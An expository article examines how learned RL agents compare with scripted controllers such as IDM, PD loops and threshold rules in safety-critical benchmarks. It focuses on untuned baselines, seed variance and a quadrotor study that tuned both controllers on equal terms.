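# Simple scripted baselines versus learned agents in safety-critical benchmarks

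## Scripted controllers, learned agents and the benchmarks that compare them

A controller is the part of a machine that decides what to do next, such as how hard a car brakes, how far a drone tilts or how many servers a website runs. In a scripted controller, also called rule-based or heuristic, engineers write the decision rule themselves as a formula or short list of conditions with at most a few dozen adjustable numbers. A learned agent, usually a neural network, is instead trained on recorded data or by trial and error. Papers that propose a learned agent commonly compare it with a scripted controller, called the baseline, and report that the agent is safer or performs better. They make the comparison on a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. It is much less clear how often the agent's advantage remains once someone has tuned the baseline as carefully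 as the agent.

*Game-Theoretic Risk-Shaped Reinforcement Learning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares a planner trained by trial and error in simulation with a scripted planner that combines the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), a car-following formula, with a fixed rule for keeping to a lane. On a long route with unsignalled junctions, a roundabout and a motorway on-ramp, the learned planner had a collision rate of 5 per cent and the scripted one 32 per cent. On a shorter route through two sets of traffic lights in dense traffic, both had a rate of 3 per cent. Four other learned planners in the same table collided more often on that route, at rates from 9 to 26 per cent.

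The wide margin on the long route may well be real, but one extra rule for giving way might have closed part of the gap, because IDM reacts to the vehicle ahead and its formula doesn't account for cars arriving from the side. A longer following distance might have closed some more. Hu and colleagues write that they carefully tuned the baselines, but they print settings only for their own method, so readers can't check IDM's. To trust the 5 against 32, readers would also need to know what each controller could observe, how much training the learned planner had, how far its results vary between training runs, and what the benchmark counted as a failure.

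### Three scripted controllers

IDM began as a traffic simulation model. In *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000) used it to reproduce jams on German motorways. Researchers later used it to control the car under test. It sets acceleration from the car's speed $v$, the gap $s$ to the vehicle ahead, and the rate $\Delta v$ at which that gap is closing.

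$$\text{acceleration} = a \;-\; a\,(v/v_0)^{\delta} \;-\; a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

The first term, $a$, makes the car accelerate. The speed term cancels this acceleration as the car nears its desired speed, and the gap term brakes the car when the actual gap is smaller than the desired gap $s^*$. Everything else in the formula is a parameter that someone has to choose.

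| Parameter | Meaning | Common motorway value |
|---|---|---|
| $v_0$ | desired speed on an empty road | 30 m/s |
| $T$ | time gap to the vehicle ahead | 1.5 s |
| $s_0$ | gap when standing still | 2 m |
| $a$ | maximum acceleration | 0.73 m/s² |
| $b$ | comfortable braking | 1.67 m/s² |
| $\delta$ | how sharply acceleration fades near $v_0$ | 4 |

With these values, a car doing 20 m/s behind another at the same speed has a desired gap of 32 metres. If the car ahead is 5 m/s slower, the desired gap grows to about 77 metres, and at an actual gap of 40 metres the following car brakes at 2.1 m/s². Reducing $T$ from 1.5 seconds to 1, with the rule otherwise unchanged, lowers the braking in the same situation to 1.5 m/s².

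The squared term also helps IDM stop sensibly. When the car approaches a standing obstacle, the constant braking that would just stop it in time is $b_k = v^2/2s$. IDM brakes at roughly $b_k^2/b$, which is gentler than $b_k$ when $b_k$ is below the comfortable braking $b$ and harder when it is above, so the braking settles towards $b$ either way. Treiber and colleagues say this behaviour makes the model collision-free. Their model covers only a single lane, though, so the result does not apply to a car that cuts in at close range or crosses at a junction.

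The choice of parameters can greatly change IDM's benchmark score. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) ran IDM on nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded real-world driving. Its score fell from 77 to 54 out of 100 when they cut the maximum acceleration from 1.0 to 0.1 m/s². The lower value is too extreme to represent ordinary poor tuning, since the car would need at least 100 seconds to reach 36 km/h. Perhaps more telling, they found no single desired speed that worked in every scenario, because any one value made the car aggressive in some or too slow in others.

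A proportional-derivative (PD) loop is simpler. It measures an error $e$, for instance how far a drone is from where it should be, and applies the correction

$$u = K_p\,e + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}.$$

The proportional part pulls the drone toward its target like a spring, and the derivative part resists motion like a damper. A constant called a gain sets the strength of each part. The drone overshoots and wobbles if the damping is too weak for the spring, and returns slowly to its target if the damping is too strong. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard controller for four-rotor drones that stacks two such loops. The first turns the position error into a desired acceleration, and from that into a desired tilt. The second turns the tilt error into a turning force. Counting each axis separately gives twelve gains, or eight if the two horizontal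 axes share theirs. Engineers usually set these by hand, often on gentle hovering flights where a bad guess is less likely to wreck the drone, and then keep the same gains for much faster flying.

Threshold rules, which compare a measurement with a set level and act on the difference, are common in computing. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on clusters of machines, includes one that decides how many copies of a service to run. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a version that multiplies the current number of copies by processor use divided by 70 per cent, rounds up, and keeps the result between 1 and 10. Four copies running at 90 per cent therefore become six. A lower target leaves more spare capacity for sudden surges but costs more money. The paper describes this controller as calibrated, but the 70 per cent target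 is the ordinary production default rather than the result of a search, so tuning might have improved even this baseline. *VERA* (2026), which proposes a learned alternative for memory allocation, lists the need for manual threshold tuning among the drawbacks of such rules. That complaint is fair, and it is also a reason to ask who did the tuning in any given comparison.

### How training produces an agent

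Imitation learning trains the controller to copy an expert. The training data pair what a driver could see with what the driver then did, and training adjusts the network's weights until its output matches the recorded action. *Perfect Prediction or Plenty of Proposals?* (2025) compares this with reinforcement learning (RL), the other main way to train a driving planner. An RL agent acts without an expert to copy, receives a numerical reward, and over many attempts shifts towards actions that bring more reward in the long run. Textbooks such as Bista's *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) use the word "policy" for the resulting rule, which maps situations to actions.

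An RL agent also depends on hand-picked numbers, because people write its reward. In the driving case above, the reward for the longer routes increases with speed, adds 100 for reaching the destination, and subtracts 1 for a collision or for running a red light. A separate limit on predicted risk, a technique from constrained RL, provides much of the safety. Training with different reward weights will produce a different driving policy.

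Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is very often the algorithm that uses rewards to improve the policy. It collects a batch of experience, makes actions that did better than expected more likely, and clips the size of each change so that one misleading batch cannot ruin the policy. *VERA* calls PPO the preferred algorithm for allocating computing resources. Kunapuli and colleagues use it for drones, and much of the driving research uses it too.

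Training involves chance, which a formula like IDM does not. The network starts from random weights, and its experience depends on which actions it happens to try. A random seed is the number that fixes these draws, so training the same algorithm with a different seed produces a different agent. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an algorithm to a breed of laboratory rat and each trained agent to a single animal, so one rat's run through a maze is weak evidence about the breed. Zhang and colleagues found that an RL algorithm called TD3 averaged 452 missed service targets on one regular traffic pattern, with a standard deviation of 413 over five seeds, because some agents had learned a workable policy and others had collapsed. Reporting only the best seed would misrepresent the algorithm. Hu and colleagues also trained five seeds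 per method, which is common practice but not a large sample.

The training budget is the amount of practice the agent gets. For tests of how fast an agent learns, Patterson and colleagues prefer to count it in steps rather than episodes (complete attempts at the task), because an agent whose episodes last longer would otherwise get more practice. Hu and colleagues trained for 1,000 or 2,000 episodes, depending on the route. Zhang and colleagues gave every algorithm 50,000 steps and concede that this was short for some, including TD3. Kunapuli and colleagues trained their drone policy for much longer, tightening its position tolerance once every 50 million steps. The tasks differ, so these figures are not directly comparable. Still, a learned agent that loses to a script after a short budget may have lost because it had too little training, just as a script that loses with its default settings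 may have lost because it was poorly tuned.

### What the benchmark counts

For these comparisons, a benchmark is safety-critical if it measures constraint violations, meaning harmful or forbidden events, as well as success at the task. In driving, these are typically collisions or run red lights, and in a data centre they are moments when the service responds too slowly or returns too many errors. *PlanRL* (2026), for example, reports how many routes its driver completes, along with pedestrian collisions, vehicle collisions and red-light infractions per kilometre.

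Some benchmarks combine safety, task completion and driving quality into one score. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving run zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. Only runs that avoid all three earn points for comfort and lane-keeping. A controller that stops and never moves again therefore scores no better than one that crashes. Whether this is appropriate depends on the purpose of the score, but a reader who sees only the average cannot tell an overcautious controller from a dangerous one.

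How the test is run matters as much as the count. In open-loop evaluation, the benchmark replays a recording and measures how closely the controller's planned path matches the human driver's. The controller's output doesn't affect the replay. In closed-loop evaluation, the controller drives the simulated car, so each action changes the situation it faces next. Dauner and colleagues show one scene in which the two methods rank two controllers in opposite order. IDM picks a different lane from the human driver, so it scores badly in open loop, but it stays on the road in closed loop. A small learned planner predicts the human's lane correctly, but when it drives, its slight errors affect its next inputs and accumulate until the car leaves the road. When they compared IDM with planners trained to forecast the human's path, they found that closer matches to the recording were associated with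 worse driving. Imitation learners are especially prone to accumulating errors because recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of recovering from mistakes.

A controller can only cause a collision in a closed-loop test, so safety claims need one. But a closed-loop test is not necessarily demanding. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026) describes a policy that drove for hours in the CARLA driving simulator without a crash or human help. It made 72,000 decisions an hour, and each observation resulted from its earlier decisions. This is good evidence that errors did not accumulate, but it provides little evidence about collisions with other traffic because there were no other vehicles on the road. The paper has also not yet quantified the result.

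Simulators can also give a controller privileged information, meaning facts it would not have in the real world, such as the exact position and speed of every vehicle, including those behind a building. This can be legitimate. *Learning by Cheating* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) first trained a driving agent that received the true layout of the scene, then used it to teach a second agent, which worked from vision alone and was the one tested. Privileged information distorts a comparison when only one side has it. *Ego2Flow* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2026) scored driving controllers on how well the traffic around them flows, and an IDM-based controller came first with 71.8 out of 100, against 54.2 for the best learned policy. The IDM controller read the simulator's state directly, while the learned policies had to work from sensor data. Some of the 17.6-point gap must come from this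 difference in information, but the experiment has no condition that separates it from the quality of the driving rule. nuPlan gives every planner perfect perception, which makes the comparison fairer but makes all the planners look better than they would with sensor data.

### A blurred border

The two kinds of controller overlap in practice. An optimiser can tune a script against the same objective used to train a neural network, as Kunapuli and colleagues did with their eight gains. The result is still a script, because people wrote the rule and the search only set the constants. Many learned agents also carry scripted checks. *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving* (2026) tests an agent with a rule-based expert, built on IDM, that overrides its unsafe actions. In one of the *PlanRL* benchmarks, adding rules to the learned driver raised its success rate from 67 to 70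 per cent, while the share of the route it completed fell from 99 to 93 per cent.

Such combinations, called hybrid controllers, make it harder to attribute a system's safety to learning. Distelzweig and colleagues built one that follows a scripted planner (PDM-Closed, an extension of IDM) by default and switches to a PPO policy only when every path the planner generates would crash, leave the road or get nowhere. Any good score for that system is therefore partly due to IDM. Language models now also write some of the scripts, including their constants.

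## How an untuned baseline produces a reported gain

A reported gain is the learned agent's score minus the baseline's, so it can be large because the agent is good or because the baseline is bad. To separate the two, let $L$ be the agent's score, $B_{\text{run}}$ the baseline's score with the settings the researchers used, and $B_{\text{tuned}}$ the score the same baseline reaches once someone has optimised its parameters for the same task and objective. Then

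$$L - B_{\text{run}} = (L - B_{\text{tuned}}) + (B_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{run}}).$$

The agent's advantage over a good script is $L - B_{\text{tuned}}$. The rest of the reported gain, $B_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{run}}$, is the tuning gap. It doesn't depend on $L$, so it is not evidence about learning. For collisions and other counts where lower is better, the same argument holds with the signs reversed.

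### One parameter in a driving benchmark

Comparing a learned planner's score with the two nuPlan scores that Dauner and colleagues report for IDM, one for each acceleration limit, gives a worked example. PlanCNN, a neural network that plans a path from an overhead picture of the scene, had the best closed-loop performance of the learned planners in the same study. nuPlan has two closed-loop tests. In the reactive test, the surrounding cars respond to the car under test, and in the non-reactive test, they repeat their recorded movements.

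| Closed-loop test | PlanCNN | IDM, limit 0.1 m/s² | IDM, limit 1.0 m/s² | Apparent gain | Tuning gap | Gain over the better IDM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 72 | 54 | 77 | +18 | 23 | −5 |
| Non-reactive | 73 | 66 | 76 | +7 | 10 | −3 |

In reactive traffic, PlanCNN appears to gain 18 points over the sluggish IDM, but it loses by 5 to IDM with the default limit. The only difference between the two comparisons is IDM's limit, since the PlanCNN network is the same in both.

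The 0.1 m/s² limit is extreme, so the example doesn't show how often this happens. IDM's best score may also be above 77, and the true tuning gap more than 23 points, because Dauner and colleagues set its parameters by hand. In the non-reactive row, the same parameter change makes less than half as much difference, so a tuning gap measured on one test can't simply be carried over to another.

### Weak learners and lucky ones

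Researchers can also run the learned agent badly, and then the comparison is biased towards the script. With $L_{\text{tuned}}$ for the score of a properly trained and tuned agent, the full sum is

$$L_{\text{run}} - B_{\text{run}} = (L_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{tuned}}) + (B_{\text{tuned}} - B_{\text{run}}) - (L_{\text{tuned}} - L_{\text{run}}).$$

Dauner and colleagues' tables probably contain an example of this. A learned planner called Urban Driver scored 50 in their reactive test, where IDM scored 77. On the leaderboard of the 2023 nuPlan competition, the nuPlan team's versions of the same two planners scored 68 and 72. IDM led by 27 points in the first test and 4 in the second. Dauner and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to different training data and settings. The two tests also use different scenarios, but this probably matters little, because their own entry scored 92 on one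 and 93 on the other.

Selecting the best result can inflate a learner's score without improving the learner. Patterson and colleagues call this maximisation bias, because the highest of several noisy measurements is, on average, higher than the true value. Suppose an algorithm's scores across training runs are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5 points. A researcher who trains five agents and reports the best will, on average, overstate the algorithm's mean score by about 6 points, or by over 9 points with twenty agents. Picking the checkpoint (a copy of the network saved partway through training) with the best test score has the same effect. Patterson and colleagues insist that the random seed is not a parameter to tune.

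Someone tuning a script can make the same mistake by trying hundreds of settings and reporting the best score on the scenarios used for the search. Then $B_{\text{tuned}}$ is too high and the learned agent looks worse than it is. Patterson and colleagues recommend choosing settings in one round of experiments and measuring the best ones in a second round with fresh seeds, which for a script would mean fresh scenarios. The related practice of tuning on some tasks and testing on others seems to be getting less common, at least among researchers who use Atari video games as a benchmark. They once had a suggested set of five games for tuning, but according to *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025), they now more often tune and report on the same games.

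Small samples make this hard to detect. In *Position*, a paper on the limits of benchmarking, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small tasks, about 334,000 times for each pairing. They then drew small samples from these runs to see how often a standard 95 per cent confidence interval missed the true average. When every task counted equally, the intervals became reliable only at around 100 seeds per pairing. Comparing two controllers that perform very differently would take fewer seeds, and these were classic tasks rather than driving simulators, but highly cited papers often use only one, three or five.

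Many papers don't report even five runs. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) checked 42 papers on reinforcement learning for language models and found evidence of repeated training runs in 10. Readers of the other 32 can't tell whether the reported run was selected because it scored well.

### How a baseline ends up weak

When an untuned baseline produces a reported gain, usually no one has cheated. Patterson and colleagues describe a "designer's curse": the inventor of an algorithm has spent months adjusting it and discarding the tasks where it fails, and cannot know the competing methods nearly as well. They imagine a researcher who uses Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft-landing game, to compare a new algorithm with DQN, an established one. The researcher runs freely available DQN code with default settings that were right for a different task, and the new algorithm looks much better. When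 Patterson and colleagues retune DQN for Lunar Lander, its performance improves greatly, and they conclude, "beware of untuned baselines". Both algorithms in this example learn, but a script with borrowed settings has the same problem, as when a drone's controller gains are chosen while it hovers and then kept for fast flight.

A heating study shows how such a gap could enter a safety-related score. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (2026) compares two RL algorithms with a rule that adjusts the thermostat. The researchers chose the RL algorithms' settings with Optuna, an automatic search tool. They give the rule's settings as fixed numbers: a tolerance of 0.5 °C around the comfort range, and targets of 18 °C for heating and 27 °C for cooling when nobody is home. They call the comparison fair because every controller has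 the same inputs and constraints, which removes one important source of bias. But the rule turns up the heating target only after a room is half a degree too cold. If the score counts time outside the comfort range, the rule will tend to lose points before it reacts. A tolerance of zero, or a slightly negative one, might avoid many of these violations but use somewhat more energy. Trying a few dozen values would take little computation compared with the 500,000 training steps each agent received.

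*When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) calls expert tuning a "hidden confound" in work where a scripted controller advises an RL agent during training, because a poorly tuned expert leaves more room for the agent to improve on it. The researchers therefore tuned their scripts by documented procedures. One was relay autotuning, an old engineering method that switches the control input back and forth, measures the resulting oscillation, and calculates the controller's gains from it without using the task's reward. For another script, they searched for the settings that earned the most reward.

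They also worry about the opposite error, that tuning on the reward gives the script information it should not have. This concern makes sense when the script is an adviser and the question is how much the agent can learn from ordinary engineering knowledge, but less so when the question is whether learning was worth the effort. The RL agent has optimised that reward for its whole training run, so tuning the script without it would reintroduce a tuning gap.

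A baseline can also use less information than the agent. *The Smart Buildings Challenge* (2026) supplies four hand-written controllers for heating and cooling, and one of them holds the same comfort range day and night. An agent that knows the time could beat this controller by saving energy overnight. Some of that gain would come only from knowing the time, and an engineer could add a time check to the script in one line. The choice of script also matters. In the challenge's public scenarios, simple on-off switching scores low. A proportional controller that also manages the hot water usually scores best, but the fixed comfort range does better in hot and humid weather. A researcher who used one script for every climate would have a weak baseline in at least some of them. The organisers avoid this problem in their own ranking by leaving the scripts out of the leaderboard score.

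A reported gain can also come from a baseline that is old or missing. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) examined papers written by AI agents and found that many compare their methods mainly with older or easier alternatives. One paper on data cleaning left out ShapleyPipe, the existing method it most resembled. Human researchers have done this for years. In driving, Dauner and colleagues observe that most work on learned planners compares them only with other learned planners. Each new network can then beat the previous one without anyone noticing that they all perform worse than a scripted planner, as PlanCNN performed worse than IDM.

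Finally, researchers can measure a good baseline badly. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers that used RL to improve language models' mathematical reasoning. The baseline here is the same model before the extra training. In most of the seven, the reported starting score was well below the official figure or the score from a standardised test. Likely causes included an awkward answer format, an unsuitable sampling setting or a limit on answer length. In quite a few cases the trained model scored below the untrained model's properly measured score. One paper had reported a gain of 21.4 percentage points from training with random rewards, which is easier to understand if some of the training only taught the model to handle the test's format. Chandak and colleagues compared published numbers and did not rerun all the experiments, so their explanation for each paper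 is partly a guess.

### Audits of whole literatures

The most thorough count comes from research on solving the equations of fluid flow with neural networks, which does not involve agents. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, looked for every article up to April 2023 that compared the speed of these networks with that of standard numerical software. They found 82, of which 76 claimed that machine learning was faster.

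McGreivy and Hakim applied two rules to the 76 articles. The comparison had to be at equal accuracy or equal running time, because standard software can also run faster if the user accepts a less accurate answer. (Comparing collision rates between controllers travelling at different speeds would break the equivalent rule in driving.) The standard method also had to be an efficient one for that equation. Sixty of the 76 articles, or 79 per cent, broke at least one rule, two were doubtful and 14 passed. When McGreivy and Hakim were unsure, they let the article pass. The articles that passed tended to report smaller gains.

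They then repeated the comparison for ten of the articles with a stronger baseline, and in seven the standard method did better. One highly cited article had reported a network about 1,000 times faster than the standard method. Against the stronger baseline it was only 7 times faster, so the weak baseline accounted for a factor of roughly 140, though the network was still useful. In another article, a reported 12-fold speed-up became a slowdown of 35 to 500 times.

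The seven out of ten is not a rate for the whole field, since McGreivy and Hakim mostly picked well-known articles on simpler problems. They also graded the articles themselves, which takes some judgement about what counts as an efficient method. They found a second problem that makes the published record look even better than weak baselines alone would. They compared the 76 winners with 60 articles on a type of network that specialists know to be slower than standard software. The speed comparison appeared in the abstracts of 80 per cent of the winners and 8 per cent of the other 60 articles.

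*How the Classical Baseline Shapes Machine-Learning Speed Claims in Topology Optimization* (2026), a newer audit of 57 articles on designing efficient shapes for mechanical parts, found a lower rate. Of the 28 speed claims that could be judged, 8 (29 per cent; 95 per cent confidence interval 13 to 49) failed McGreivy and Hakim's test. All eight compared designs of unequal quality. None was found to break the rule about efficient standard software, but only because the articles often gave too little detail to tell, so the 29 per cent may be too low.

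Recommender systems, which suggest films or articles to users, offer a closer parallel to scripted controllers because their simple methods are short rules with a few parameters. In *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019) collected 18 neural methods from leading conferences between 2015 and 2018 but could reproduce only seven. They tuned each simple method with an automatic search over 35 settings and left the neural methods at the settings their inventors reported as best for the same data. Simple rules often beat six of the seven neural methods. The seventh beat the simple rules but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

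CMN, one of the six, is an example of the problem. Its inventors compared it with a nearest-neighbour rule, which recommends items similar to those a user already likes, but they left out one of the rule's usual parameters and gave no details of how they tuned it. On one dataset, CMN placed the right item among its top five suggestions 80.7 per cent of the time, while the best simple method managed 82.3 per cent after tuning. The margin is small, but the original paper had reported a win for CMN. On another dataset, CMN beat all the personalised rules but lost to a list of the most popular items, which is the same for everyone, by 42 per cent to 54. In a longer study, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

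In a setting closer to control, *Importance of Using Appropriate Baselines for Evaluation of Data-Efficiency* (Kielak, 2020) retested two claims about RL agents that play Atari games. It is a pair of case studies rather than an audit, and it compares learned agents with each other, not with scripts. The first claim came from *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (2019), which introduced SimPLe, an agent that builds a model of a game and practises inside it. The 2019 paper reported that SimPLe learned faster than Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on nearly every game.

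Kielak found that SimPLe also got far more training out of each step of real play. Rainbow normally updates its network once every four steps. SimPLe takes 800,000 practice steps for every 6,400 real ones, which at Rainbow's rate would amount to about 31 updates per real step. Kielak raised Rainbow's rate to eight updates per step and gave both agents 100,000 steps of real play. Each agent won 13 of the 26 games, but SimPLe needed more than three weeks of computing and the modified Rainbow less than a day. The second claim concerned a method called EBU, which had beaten ordinary DQN on 20 of 25 games. When DQN could update more often, EBU beat it on only 14.

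SimPLe's inventors had tuned Rainbow for learning from little data. Kielak's version still beat theirs on all 26 games, so saying that a baseline was tuned isn't enough unless the search covered the settings that matter. Kielak chose eight updates because that number gave the best results, so maximisation bias could explain part of the tie with SimPLe. But *When to use parametric models in reinforcement learning?* (2019) had already questioned the same comparison, and *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, a later paper which proposes its own method, accepts that a suitably tuned Rainbow can match SimPLe.

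The evidence on weak baselines is therefore thinner for learned agents than for fluid equations and film recommendations. The fluid and recommender audits show that weak baselines can be widespread in a literature. The reasons they give, such as pressure for positive results and little expertise in the older method, plausibly apply to RL, but the audits don't show how common the problem is there. Jordan and colleagues surveyed RL directly and found that 131 of the 144 papers from NeurIPS 2022 that were not mainly theoretical compared methods on benchmarks. They didn't count how many tuned their baselines or included a scripted one. A survey by Kunapuli and colleagues comes closest, but it covers only quadrotors.

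Even when every method is well tuned, a gain on one benchmark may not carry over to another. Barkley and Fridovich-Keil (2024), in *Stealing That Free Lunch*, found that a family of RL methods that does well on one popular set of simulated control tasks can do much worse on a second set, although the tasks are similar and use the same physics software. Vinitsky (2026), in *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, argues that experienced readers have responded by ignoring the results sections of RL papers. In his view, this is why the field still relies on PPO after ten years. He offers no data, but ignoring results would be sensible when they reflect both an algorithm's merit and its rivals' bad settings.

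### When the default is the right baseline

A building manager might reply that tuning the baseline is unnecessary. If most heating systems run on their standard settings for years, the useful question is whether an agent beats those settings, not whether it beats an optimised script that nobody has installed. *Building2Building* (2026) takes roughly this position. Its main baseline is a set of rules inspired by an industry guideline, and the stated reason is that real buildings widely use this kind of control. The benchmark divides each agent's score by the rules' score. Patterson and colleagues likewise accept default settings when the aim is to compare two finished pieces of software rather than the ideas behind them.

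Language-model research has a similar dispute. To measure how much a model gains from writing out its reasoning, researchers need its score without reasoning. They can get it by asking for the answer alone or by forcing the model to begin with the answer. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) found that, in about one in five pairs of models, this choice changes which model gains more. The paper recommends measuring under the conditions in which the model will be used, rather than relying on one baseline for every purpose.

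The reply is a good one, but it supports only the claim that the agent would do better than the controller now installed at this site. That claim holds only if the baseline is what people really run there. The 70 per cent target in Kubernetes is a valid baseline for a company that has never changed it, but not for one whose engineers adjust it every month. Even with a valid baseline, the result doesn't show that learning outperforms rule-based control in general.

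Sometimes engineers can't retune the script on the live system. Patterson and colleagues point out that data centre operators, for example, can't try out many cooling settings there. But operators can't let an untrained RL agent experiment freely on the live system either, so the agent will usually have trained in a simulator, where an engineer could also tune the script. The script's default settings are the natural baseline only if neither controller gets any preparation for the site.

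Comparing a learned agent only with a baseline's default settings leaves out the easiest alternative, which is to retune the baseline where that is possible. In the nuPlan example, an operator whose cars ran IDM with the 0.1 m/s² limit would gain 18 points in reactive traffic by switching to PlanCNN, and 23 by raising the limit to 1.0.

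## Tuning both controllers on equal terms: the quadrotor study

Kunapuli and colleagues retuned the scripted controller for quadrotors (four-rotor drones) and compared it again with a learned agent. They optimised the script's gains on the reward used to train the agent, prepared both controllers on the same flights, and gave both the same advance notice of the path. They also restored the usual unfair conditions one at a time, which shows how much of a reported improvement each could explain.

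In the main task, the drone has to face a set direction while following a target along a Lissajous curve, a looping path made from a separate sine wave on each axis. It starts up to half a metre off target along each axis and facing a random direction, so every flight involves correcting an initial error as well as tracking the target. In a second task, it has to reach a fixed point from up to two metres away and hover there. Some tests use a plain quadrotor, and others use one with a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the target.

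### Two loops and a neural network

The script is the two-loop drone controller introduced earlier, known as a geometric controller. Its position loop computes a desired acceleration:

$$\mathbf{a}_{\text{des}} = -K_p(\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}_d) - K_v(\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_d) + g\,\mathbf{z} + \ddot{\mathbf{p}}_d$$

Here $\mathbf{p}$ and $\mathbf{v}$ are the drone's position and velocity, the subscript $d$ marks the target's values, and $g\,\mathbf{z}$ offsets gravity. A quadrotor can push only along its own vertical axis, so the direction of this acceleration determines how the drone must tilt. The attitude loop corrects the tilt and heading. It computes the error directly from the desired and actual orientations rather than from separate roll, pitch and heading angles, which become ambiguous at steep tilts.

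The last term, the target's own acceleration, is called feedforward. It lets the drone accelerate with the target before an error appears, whereas the gain terms respond only once there is an error. If the target accelerates steadily at 4 m/s² and the position gain $K_p$ is 10, a drone without feedforward ends up 40 cm behind, because the formula outputs 4 m/s² only when the error is that large. The attitude loop also has feedforward terms, for how fast the desired orientation turns.

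The learned agent is a network with three layers of 256 units. Its basic inputs are 21 numbers that describe the drone's errors in position, orientation, velocity and rotation, plus the direction of gravity. It outputs a total thrust and three torques, the same commands that the geometric controller issues. PPO trained it on 4,096 simulated drones at once for about 200 million steps, which took half an hour on one graphics card. The policy and the helper network that PPO trains beside it together have 275,717 parameters, while the geometric controller has eight gains to adjust.

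Apart from a constant for the length of a time step, both controllers maximise the same reward:

$$r = 15\,e^{-\|\mathbf{p}-\mathbf{p}_d\|/\delta} - 4\,|\psi-\psi_d| - 0.05\,\|\mathbf{v}-\mathbf{v}_d\| - 0.01\,\|\boldsymbol{\omega}-\boldsymbol{\omega}_d\|$$

Perfect tracking earns 15 points. Here $\psi$ is the heading, $\boldsymbol{\omega}$ is the rotation rate, and $\delta$ is the position tolerance, which shrank from 0.8 m to 0.1 m during training. A 10 cm error lowers the score by 1.8 points when $\delta$ is 0.8 m and by 9.5 when it is 0.1 m. The reported scores are only plausible if $\delta$ was near 0.8 m, since one controller with a position error of about 0.4 m still averaged 11.6.

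### What earlier comparisons left unequal

Kunapuli and colleagues describe three asymmetries. The first is the objective. Researchers train the RL agent on a reward that matches the test, but adjust the script by hand until it flies well enough. The second is the tuning data, which differ when the script flies fast paths with gains tuned for hovering. The third is information about the future path. Some learned policies receive a list of upcoming waypoints, while the script they are compared with has its feedforward terms set to zero or replaced by an integral term, which adds up past errors.

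The quadrotor study checked twelve earlier papers for these problems, reading the code where it was available. Five were about geometric and related controllers and included no learned agent. Of the seven about learned agents, three had no geometric baseline. The other four all optimised the agent, but not the geometric controller, for the objective. Only one of these, a 2023 paper on a tracking controller called DATT, also had the other two asymmetries. In the other three, neither controller was trained or tuned on moving targets or given the future path. The survey, which the study describes as partial, is therefore good evidence that unequal objectives are common, but its evidence on data and waypoints comes from a single comparison.

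To give both controllers the same objective, Kunapuli and colleagues tuned the eight gains with Optuna's Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next settings to try. They ran this search on the agent's training paths. Both controllers also received the next ten waypoints. The network takes these as extra inputs, and the geometric controller estimates its feedforward terms from the differences between them.

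The table shows how the geometric controller performed on the vehicle with the arm when one of these conditions changed and the others stayed equal.

| Geometric controller | Average reward | Position error (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Equal terms | 13.79 | 0.136 |
| Gains optimised for hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 |
| Gains set by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 |
| No feedforward | 11.94 | 0.318 |
| Integral term instead of feedforward | 11.52 | 0.350 |

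The RL policy averaged 13.62 with its waypoints. It would have had a reported gain of 1.68 points over a script without feedforward, but it scored 0.17 points lower than the full script. The waypoints matter just as much to the agent, whose score fell to 11.56 without them.

The tuning gap from hand-set gains is only 0.30 points, but that is enough to change the winner, since RL beats the hand-tuned script by 0.13. The gap could well be larger in other laboratories, because the people who set these gains by hand were experts in this controller and tuned it for the right paths, which is more care than most baselines get.

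### The scores over 1,000 flights

When both controllers are tuned on equal terms, each outperforms the other on one of the two vehicles. The position and heading errors are root-mean-square averages, which give large errors extra weight.

| Vehicle | Controller | Average reward | Position error (m) | Heading error (rad) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | RL | 14.20 | 0.119 | 0.274 |
| Plain quadrotor | Geometric | 13.45 | 0.158 | 0.483 |
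| With arm | RL | 13.62 | 0.118 | 0.487 |
| With arm | Geometric | 13.79 | 0.136 | 0.405 |

Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that geometric control outperforms RL on the reward. Their results support this only for the vehicle with the arm. On the plain quadrotor, RL leads by a margin more than four times as large. In the abstract of the conference version, they go further and write that geometric control performs "on par or better than RL in most practical settings". Their conclusion on the project page, that there is no clear winner, fits the table better.

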